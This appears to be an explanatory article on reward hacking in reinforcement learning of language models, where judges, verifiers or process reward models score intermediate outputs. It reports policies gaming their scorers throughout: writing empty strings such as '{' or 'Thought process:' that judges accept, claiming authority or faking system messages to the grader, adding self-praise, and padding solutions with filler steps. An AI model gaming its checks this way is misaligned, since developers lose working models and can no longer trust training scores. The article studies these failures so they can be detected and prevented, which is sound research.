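# Reward hacking when a judge or verifier scores a model's intermediate outputs

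## How intermediate outputs are scored during training

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to collect its reward without doing the work that the reward was meant to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest scoring procedure looks only at the final answer. Many developers of language models now also reward what the model produces along with that answer, including reasoning steps, search queries, citations and the layout of the response. These rewards are often easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. *GRASP* (2026), which trains a search agent with separate rewards for reading, searching and finishing quickly, warns that a model may maximize the easier intermediate signals while its final answers get worse.

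The policy is the model being trained, and an intermediate output is anything it produces before or alongside its final answer. A verifier decides whether an output passes a check. It can be an ordinary program or a second language model, which is then called a judge. The policy receives the outcome reward for a correct final answer. A sub-reward is the component of the total reward that it receives for passing one check.

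### One training step of a search agent

Search agents are a convenient example because they produce nearly every kind of intermediate output. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open eight-billion-parameter model to write long, cited answers to research questions. At each training step, the model writes eight responses to each of 32 questions. At any point in a response, it can think, call a search tool, cite or answer. When it calls a tool, a program runs the search and appends the results to the text, and the model continues from there. It can make at most ten calls per response. Tags (short labels that open and close a passage) mark off the parts so that a program can find them. Under the prompt in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the model still puts its reasoning, search calls and answer between separate tags.

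A plain program checks the format and gives 0.5 for a tagged answer, 0.3 for at least one tagged citation and 0.2 for at least one search query, whether or not the answer is true. Another program counts the non-empty queries and divides by three, up to a maximum of 1, so three searches on any subject get the full score.

A program looks up every cited identifier in the store of retrieved snippets, and the share it finds there makes up 40 percent of the citation reward. The rest comes from a judge, which reads each claim alongside the snippets cited for it and rates whether the support is full, partial or absent and whether the snippets are relevant. The judge also decides whether each uncited claim needed a citation.

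Last comes the rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular question. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini in the main run, sees the question, the response and one criterion, and returns 0, 0.5 or 1. The rubric score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\text{judge}_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$; criteria that describe faults carry negative weights. This score grades the finished answer as a whole and no intermediate step. It stands in for the outcome reward, because a request for a literature review has no single right answer to match.

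Unlike these checks, the ones in *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) grade the reasoning of an agent that answers short factual questions. In one, a judge marks whether the thinking that follows each batch of search results is based on those results. A large judge would have been too slow and costly to call throughout training, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reproduce its labels. The smaller judge agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 test cases. A second check uses a string match to test whether the answer appears in the last passage of thinking.

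A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a PRM, which predicts whether a step is good, from a program, which establishes whether the step has some stated property. Like a judge's scores, a PRM's predictions can be wrong in systematic ways, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can exploit such errors. Program checks are exact but usually test something narrow. For example, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), the system AutoRefine gives its retrieval reward when the reference answer occurs in the notes that the policy wrote while refining its search results. This check is easy to compute, but it does not establish whether the notes support the answer or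 merely contain it.

### From several scores to one number

The training algorithm needs a single reward for each response. The common recipe is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_{\text{outcome}}\,s_{\text{outcome}} + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots,$$

where each $s$ is the score from one check. Zhou and colleagues gave a right answer a weight of 1.0, reasoning grounded in the search results 0.05, and an answer found in the reasoning 0.02. Raising either of the small weights above 0.05 hurt performance.

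Other designs make one reward depend on another. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a common scheme that multiplies the answer score by a format score of 0 or 1, so a badly formatted response receives no reward. *SIGHT* (2026) subtracts up to a full point for bad format and rewards useful evidence only when the answer has scored zero. A gate gives a sub-reward only if another condition holds. *GRASP* rewards finishing in few turns only when the answer reward exceeds 0.5, since a quick guess would otherwise receive the bonus. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds its citation score only to responses with the right answer.

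The total still says little until something sets it against an expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and Shao and colleagues used in a modified form, takes the expectation from the other responses to the same question. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of that response, $\bar R$ is the mean reward of its group (all the responses to the same question), and $\text{std}(R)$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic version every token the policy wrote gets the same advantage, so credit for a good citation also goes to the wrong answer beneath it. *DeepSeekMath* has a step-by-step version too, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized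 scores of the steps from there on.

An invented example shows what the division does. Suppose a response earns 1 for a right answer, 0.2 for passing a citation check and 0.1 for valid format. The policy writes eight responses, and two of them, A and B, reach the right answer. The last two columns show the same eight responses as if A and B had also got the answer wrong.

| Response | Right answer | Citation check | Format check | Reward | Advantage | Reward if all are wrong | Advantage if all are wrong |
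|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | pass | pass | 1.3 | +1.90 | 0.3 | +1.24 |
| B | yes | fail | pass | 1.1 | +1.47 | 0.1 | −0.56 |
| C | no | pass | pass | 0.3 | −0.24 | 0.3 | +1.24 |
| D | no | pass | pass | 0.3 | −0.24 | 0.3 | +1.24 |
| E | no | fail | pass | 0.1 | −0.67 | 0.1 | −0.56 |
| F | no | fail | pass | 0.1 | −0.67 | 0.1 | −0.56 |
| G | no | fail | pass | 0.1 | −0.67 | 0.1 | −0.56 |
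| H | no | fail | fail | 0.0 | −0.88 | 0.0 | −1.46 |

In the mixed group, the mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Response C, which is wrong but well cited, has a reward of 0.3. This is below average, so training discourages it. In the group where every answer is wrong, the mean is 0.16 and the standard deviation is only 0.11. The same response with the same reward is now above average, and training strongly reinforces it, including its wrong answer.

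Smaller weights would not help. Cutting the citation and format rewards to a tenth would leave the last column unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A low weight protects the outcome reward only in groups where some answers are right and others wrong. On questions that the policy cannot yet solve, the sub-rewards are the whole training signal, however small their weights. A gate that required a right answer would remove that signal by setting all eight rewards to zero.

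The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation biases training toward questions whose responses score nearly alike. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division. C's advantage in the all-wrong group would then be 0.14, but a rare success on a hard question would also count for less.

### Why developers reward intermediate outputs

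With an outcome reward alone, all eight responses in the all-wrong group would score zero, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Researchers call such a reward sparse. *Search-G1* (2026) uses a reward designed partly to separate responses that would tie on correctness alone. Sub-rewards let the policy learn how to search even from failed searches, provided the check gives better searches higher scores.

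The gain is not guaranteed. When Shao and colleagues split one training run into branches with and without the citation reward, the two performed about equally well. The researchers turned the reward off after 650 steps, then turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped.

Outcome rewards are sparse, and developers also object that they reward right answers reached by wrong methods. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how common such answers are in tests of finished models. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The problem required a number-theoretic derivation, but the model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until a set matched. Across eleven models, 8.2 to 44.1 percent of the answers credited as correct came from such shortcuts.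 Among all solutions, right or wrong, the shortcut rate was 2.2 percent on easy problems, 28.3 percent on competition problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark.

These figures rest on a panel of judges that missed 39 percent of the shortcuts confirmed by experts and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds, but with those error rates that holds only where shortcuts make up more than about 30 percent of solutions; below that, false alarms would outnumber misses. The panel flagged just 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems, however, so its false alarm rate can't be 17 percent everywhere. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence. An instruction that forbade shortcuts and allowed the models to give up cut reported accuracy from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, while the share of answers both right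 and properly derived fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent, so most of the lost score had come from shortcuts. The study measured evaluation rather than training, but an outcome reward that compares only final answers would also give credit for correct answers reached by shortcuts.

Zhou and colleagues found a related gap in Search-R1, a search agent trained on outcome rewards alone. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, only 56 percent of the agent's passages of thinking were faithful to the search results just before them.

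Process supervision predates these agents. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that the two kinds of feedback gave similar final-answer error rates on grade-school problems (23.5 percent with outcome feedback, 22.3 percent with process feedback). Among correct answers, 12.4 percent contained a reasoning error in the best model trained directly on final answers, against 3.8 percent with the best process-based method. The raters disagreed enough that the 12.4 percent figure could be anywhere from 2.1 to 22.8 percent. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then collected 800,000 human labels on single steps and trained a process reward model (PRM) that picked out a correct solution to 78.2 percent of a set of competition problems. Their PRM only chose among solutions from a fixed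 model, which is a much easier test than having a policy train against it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that PRMs often do better than outcome-based models at selecting solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they may suffer severe reward hacking.

### What counts as reward hacking

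The formal definition starts from two reward functions, the true one that expresses what the developer wants and the proxy that training uses. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair hackable if two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

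A proxy reward can be hacked if some change of behaviour raises it and lowers the true reward. One example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which is worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, none of the robot's fixed cleaning plans scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, even though the proxy leaves out the kitchen.

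Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. By this standard, practically every sub-reward is hackable. But the definition concerns what could happen, and a particular training run may never find a change that raises the sub-reward while lowering the true reward.

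*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when optimizing a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which excludes scores that never made sense as proxies.

That threshold is strict for a run with many sub-rewards. A policy may improve for a while and then stall, still above its starting point, while padded citations keep raising its reward. A practical definition that also covers this case is that reward hacking occurs when the policy's reward rises because of flaws in the scoring while the intended quality stalls or falls.

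Random scoring error slows learning but gives the policy no behaviour to exploit. If a verifier reverses its verdict at random on 10 percent of outputs, good outputs pass 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent, so good outputs still receive more reward on average.

A judge can have a fixed bias without causing reward hacking. Adding 0.1 to every score has no effect under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. If a judge favours long answers, a developer could measure that flaw before training starts, without involving the policy. The flaw leads to reward hacking only if the policy responds by writing longer answers that earn more without being better.

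The sign of reward hacking is a training score that rises while a separate measure of true quality stays flat or falls. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the typical pattern, in which both rise at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. The training score alone cannot reveal hacking, because it looks the same in a run that is going well. A gap between the two measures isn't proof of hacking either. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward in training did not necessarily mean higher scores on their benchmarks. Hacking could explain this, but so could a policy that overfitted its training questions, or benchmarks that measure something different from the training reward. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to read the outputs and find what the policy is being rewarded for.

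## How a policy finds a flaw in its judge

A policy in training cannot inspect its judge, so it can find a flaw only by chance, when it produces a response that exploits one. Whether such responses then become more common depends largely on how often the policy produces them and how often the judge accepts them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in their judge when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently marked correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that 94 percent of outputs became "Thought Process:".

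Most controlled experiments on this process use judges that grade a final answer or a whole response, not an intermediate output. The training algorithm receives only a number in either case, so the same process could occur with a judge that scores citations or reasoning steps.

### Empty answers that judges accept

A verifier's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs of a given kind that it accepts. After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues measured the FPR of ten existing judges on ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. The average FPR across five question sets was 80.6 percent for Llama 3 70B, 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6 percent for GPT-4o, 12.4 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1. The rate varied widely between question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7 percent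 of high-school competition problems, but to none of the questions in a set covering many subjects.

Bigger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the FPR was low at 7 to 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average FPR to 50.9 percent, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Retraining was the fix that worked. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1 percent of the empty answers, and its agreement with human graders did not fall.

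These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones vary in how easily they are fooled. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two judges released in 2026 on 471 math problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 84.7 percent of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" for 1.5 percent and almost never accepted other such strings.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to such flaws. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recognize correct math answers that a rule-based check had missed, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then trained a policy with the rule-based check first and the judge as a second opinion. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's grades for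 samples from the same run showed no such improvement and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

No hacking appeared when the researchers used the original, less accurate version of the judge, even though that version had accepted 23.6 percent of empty symbols in a separate test, compared with 29.5 percent for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was not strong enough to exploit it. Only xVerify, a third kind of judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did well in both the test and training. It accepted hardly any of the test patterns, and its scores during training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

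### Exposure

A pattern earns reward only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues use the word propensity, written $\hat p$, for the share of the policy's responses that show a given pattern. Multiplying it by the judge's FPR for that pattern, and by the number $N$ of responses per training step, gives the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}.$$

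The expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training is the number of responses per step, times the fraction that are exploits (the propensity), times the rate at which the judge accepts them. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, 1.2 percent of them consist of "{", and the judge accepts "{" 63 percent of the time. The policy produces about three such answers per step, and the judge rewards about 1.9 of them. These rewards raise the propensity, which leads to more rewards in later steps. If the judge accepted "{" only 13 percent of the time, the same policy would start with 0.4 rewarded exploits per step, and this feedback loop would start much more slowly.

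Those two acceptance rates are for the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues' experiment and for its original version. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against each judge. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, even though the fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers.

### Predicting the first exploit

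To test exposure more broadly, Lyu and colleagues assembled 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. They include empty symbols, gibberish, bare claims that the answer is correct, and instructions to the grader. Lyu and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO on math problems with integer answers. Its only reward was a judge's verdict on the final answer, while a hidden rule-based check recorded whether the answer was right.

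This policy almost never wrote any of the patterns on its own; they made up 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. The researchers therefore introduced them before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of these with each pattern. They rotated the three doses across three starting policies, so that every pattern received every dose regardless of its FPR. This separates dose from FPR, which might otherwise be correlated.

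The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four runs paired each of four judges with three starting policies on both hard and easy problems. Nine runs used the other three judges, which the researchers had held back to test whether the results carried over. The last three runs used policies without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points on two evaluations in a row.

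The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false positive rate (FPR) and propensity. That pattern had the highest FPR in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

In runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97 percent of the time, and false positive rate alone did so 94 percent of the time. Exposure did better mostly on strings that a judge readily accepts but the policy rarely writes.

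Exposure also predicted when a pattern would take off. A pattern took off after it had collected between 234 and 804 rewards, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. By the formula that the researchers fitted, the pattern in the worked example would take off around step 140. Its exposure is very close to 1.92, and no pattern below that level took off in the main runs.

With all 14 patterns planted, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were junk. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose pairs that exposure ranked differently from one of its factors. In one run, the policy claimed special authority for its answer in 2.1 percent of responses, and the judge accepted this 61 percent of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The policy gave an empty explanation in 0.6 percent of responses, and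 the judge accepted it 90 percent of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The claim of authority took off first, at step 60. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

Another four runs repeated earlier ones with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. Predictions based on exposure, recorded in advance, were right in three of the four runs, while predictions based on FPR alone were right in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that had previously spread first, another pattern began to spread only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. In the run where the exposure-based prediction was wrong, the predicted pattern was fake system messages, which the judge accepted 30 percent of the time. They never spread because the judge accepted 26 percent of the policy's responses overall, so a fake system message received barely more reward than the average response.

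The first exploit doesn't always last. In six runs, a second pattern rose sharply later, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the first. In one run, "{", with an FPR of 69 percent, rose sharply at step 40. "Thought process:", with an FPR of 86 percent, followed at step 50 and had replaced it by step 300. Once nearly every response in a group is an exploit, the group's average reward approaches the first exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can become more common. The policy must also still be producing that pattern. In another run, the policy had stopped producing the pattern with the higher rate, and the first exploit stayed.

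The main limit of the experiments by Lyu and colleagues is that none of the three runs without planted patterns showed any exploitation within 300 steps. Even if a judge had accepted every degenerate answer that the untouched policy wrote, the exposure would have been below 0.03. Exploitation would then take more than 10,000 steps according to the timing formula, though it is doubtful that the formula holds that far outside its data. Other policies start exploiting their judges much sooner. Huang and colleagues planted nothing in their 7-billion-parameter policy, and it was hacking by iteration 450. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues show what happens once a pattern is common enough, but not how common such patterns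 are in the models that developers train.

An exposure audit also needs a list of patterns to look for. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a way to find unlisted ones. A second model repeatedly rewrote the policy's instructions to raise the policy's reward, which took 20 to 160 times fewer calls to the policy than training it with reinforcement learning. In one task with an intermediate output, the policy links two words through a chain of common phrases, then must list everything that might be wrong with the chain. The judge reads this self-criticism before grading the chain, so the policy earns more by admitting no faults. The rewritten instructions often stated such strategies in plain words, which a developer could then look for in a judge audit.

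### Why hard prompts matter

Two patterns with the same exposure can fare very differently, because a reward is worth more in some groups than in others. Take a group of eight responses in which the judge accepts a share $q$. Under GRPO, each accepted response receives the advantage

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If an exploit is the only accepted response in a group of eight, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts half the group, it is about 0.9. A rejected response is also penalized less on hard prompts, with an advantage of about −0.4 when only one response is accepted and −0.9 when half are. The training software computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator. With eight, as in the earlier worked example, these values would be about 7 percent larger.

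Averaging over accepted and rejected copies of a pattern gives its expected advantage, which is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

A pattern therefore becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. In the early steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of responses to easy ones. An exploit with a false positive rate of 63 percent would have an expected advantage of about +1 on the hard problems but roughly none on the easy ones, where the judge accepts honest attempts about as often.

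The experiment by Lyu and colleagues supports this. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. No pair showed the reverse. The frequency of patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed flat on easy problems. The judges accepted the planted patterns at the same rate, 14.7 percent, on both sets, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems. However, the two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty was not the only difference.

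Dropping the division by the standard deviation would not close the gap. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted response would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems. For sub-rewards, the extreme case is the all-wrong group in the earlier worked example.

The comparison with the group average also explains why a judge can be accurate overall and still be open to hacking. According to the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training improves a policy whenever the judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones, and makes it worse when the reverse is true. The judges that Lyu and colleagues measured easily met the condition for improvement, with a balanced accuracy of 93 to 99 percent on the policy's ordinary answers. But the mathematical model assigns a single false positive rate to all bad answers. A judge can have a low average rate because it rejects nearly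 every ordinary mistake, yet still accept "{" most of the time.

The average is a better guide when errors are scattered. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied policies trained on coding problems with weak unit tests, which let some incorrect programs pass. Across three families of models, the share of incorrect programs that passed did not grow during training, probably because a bug that one set of tests misses doesn't help on the next problem, while "{" works on most of them. Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast from experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who built a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger word. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because its average advantage was too small.

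In coding, how often a policy hacks at the start of training is a poor guide to when hacking will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which the policy could cheat by exploiting the test program, with no judge involved. Policies that cheated more at the start were not always quicker to reach the point where half their responses were cheating. Writing more responses per problem brought that point forward by making a rare exploit more likely to turn up. Moving from easy problems to hard ones also brought it forward, possibly because correct solutions were too rare by the end to compete with the exploit. Reordering the same problems with the help of a simulator delayed the takeover by 97 percent on average. Exposure is therefore more useful for ranking patterns within one run than for predicting when hacking will take over across different training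 setups.

Difficulty may also make models more inclined to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that had already been trained played games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi at five levels of difficulty, and they always had a way to cheat. Most cheated more as the games got harder. The models weren't being trained as they played, so the size of the advantage can't explain the increase.

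### Biases that accompany good work

Many of the features that judges favour also occur in good responses, unlike an answer of "{", which is always wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment called CHERRL to study these features. One judge scores the whole response against a rubric. A second judge checks only for one chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present. Because the system records the two scores separately, the researchers can see when the policy starts optimizing for the bonus.

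Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. For each set, they tried a second judge with each of four biases, rewarding certain words (such as "empower"), a polite or reassuring tone, praise for the response itself, or a rigid layout. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the total reward had diverged from the rubric score and the favoured feature had become common among top-scoring responses. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

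To explain the differences in timing, they computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses. If 10 percent of successful responses contained self-praise and 17 percent of unsuccessful ones did, the odds ratio would be about 0.54.

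| Tasks | Bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |

Within each set of tasks, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task makes a feature more common if it accompanies good work, so the policy discovers the bonus sooner. Six runs are thin support for this, and the results weaken when two of the settings are repeated with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, the layout bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench, yet the policy began exploiting it more than 180 steps later.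 The pattern may hold only within one kind of task.

No hacking appeared in the remaining two settings, tone on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how seldom the policy closed an instruction-following task with kind wishes or answered a medical question in a rigid layout. This fits the account based on exposure, since the policy had few chances to earn the reward that the second judge would give for these features.

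Hacking also grows faster when the policy can easily produce the favoured feature. After onset, the share of responses with the favoured feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one with the layout bias. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66 percent of the time and the other features 95 to 100 percent.

Hacking reduced the policy's ability. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bias. It scored 27.3 after training with a bias toward certain words or layout, and 23.7 with a bias toward self-praise. On HealthBench, training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bias, the score fell to 36.1. It rose only to 44.4 with a bias toward certain words and 43.2 with a bias toward tone, so in these two cases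 the policy lost most of the improvement it could have had.

The loss did not show up on every test. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge favors the same features.

### Detecting the onset from training logs

In an ordinary training run nobody has the separate rubric score, so someone has to notice the change from the responses. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this. It receives the rubrics and a log of prompts, responses and total scores, but not the rubric score or any hint of the bias. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how common the suspected feature is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

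Over the six runs with hacking, the agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by 120 steps in total, or an average of 20 per run. The layout run accounted for 82 of those steps, and hacking emerged so gradually there that the reference onset has a range of 142 steps. The agent's estimates fell outside the reference ranges by a total of 11 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 steps in total with the same underlying model. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, did not detect the hacking in three of the six runs.

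The agent was better at detecting when hacking began than at identifying the bias behind it. On HealthBench, the word bias rewarded closing lines such as "feel free to ask". The agent placed the onset five steps too early and cited those lines as evidence, but identified the problem as responses getting longer. The researchers tested the agent only on runs in which hacking had occurred, so its false-alarm rate on runs without hacking is unknown.

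## Scores for each reasoning step

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and the developer combines those scores into a reward. A policy can exploit both the PRM's mistakes about single steps and the rule for combining scores. Policies that do this tend either to pad their solutions with steps that contribute nothing or to stop after a sentence. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists both among the common forms of reward hacking, along with reasoning that never gets to solving the problem.

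### How a PRM learns its scores

The training data are solutions divided into steps, with a label of 1 for each correct step and 0 for each incorrect one. The PRM reads the question and the solution up to step $k$ and outputs a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1. As Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, explain, training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss

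$$-\sum_k \big[\,y_k\log r_k+(1-y_k)\log(1-r_k)\,\big],$$

where $y_k$ is the label. The loss is small when correct steps get high scores and incorrect steps get low ones, so $r_k$ becomes an estimate of the probability that step $k$ is correct.

Lightman and colleagues collected their labels from people. A cheaper method has a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and labels the step by how many attempts reach the right answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that these labels are often worse than human ones. The labels also change what the score means, from "this step is correct" to "this solution is likely to succeed from here".

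Neither kind of label shows whether a step was needed. "We need to find the tenth term" is correct and doesn't harm the solution, so it can earn a good score every time the model repeats it.

### Sums, last steps and minimums

The table applies four combining rules to four invented responses.

| Response | Sum | Last step | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five useful steps at 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
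| The same five steps plus ten of padding, all at 0.8 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Four useful steps at 0.9 and a hard one in the middle at 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| One harmless sentence at 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a solution with five steps scored 0.8 each earns 4, and one padded to fifteen such steps earns 12. An outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer is too small to offset this difference, since a wrong padded solution would still earn 12 and a correct short one 5.

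Gao and colleagues observed this in training. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for right answers to competition problems and added the PRM's score for every step. The policy became less accurate than one trained on the outcome reward alone, and its solutions grew much longer. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." (0.98) and "Solve." (0.93), then single words and an emoji that scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total came to 146.42. The PRM gave the later steps low scores, but each one still raised the total because no score could fall below zero.

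The researchers also tampered with correct solutions by appending nonsense steps or repeating a step from the middle. The tampered versions received far higher summed rewards than the originals.

Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole response removes the reward for padding, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. But an extra step can lower it. If a policy attempts a problem it cannot solve, it will probably write at least one doubtful step, and the whole response then gets that step's score. A harmless sentence that attempts nothing has no doubtful step, so it can score higher. Multiplying the step scores makes this bias stronger, because every score below 1 lowers the product.

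The last-step rule is indifferent to length. It pays for any text, of any kind, that leaves the PRM confident at the end.

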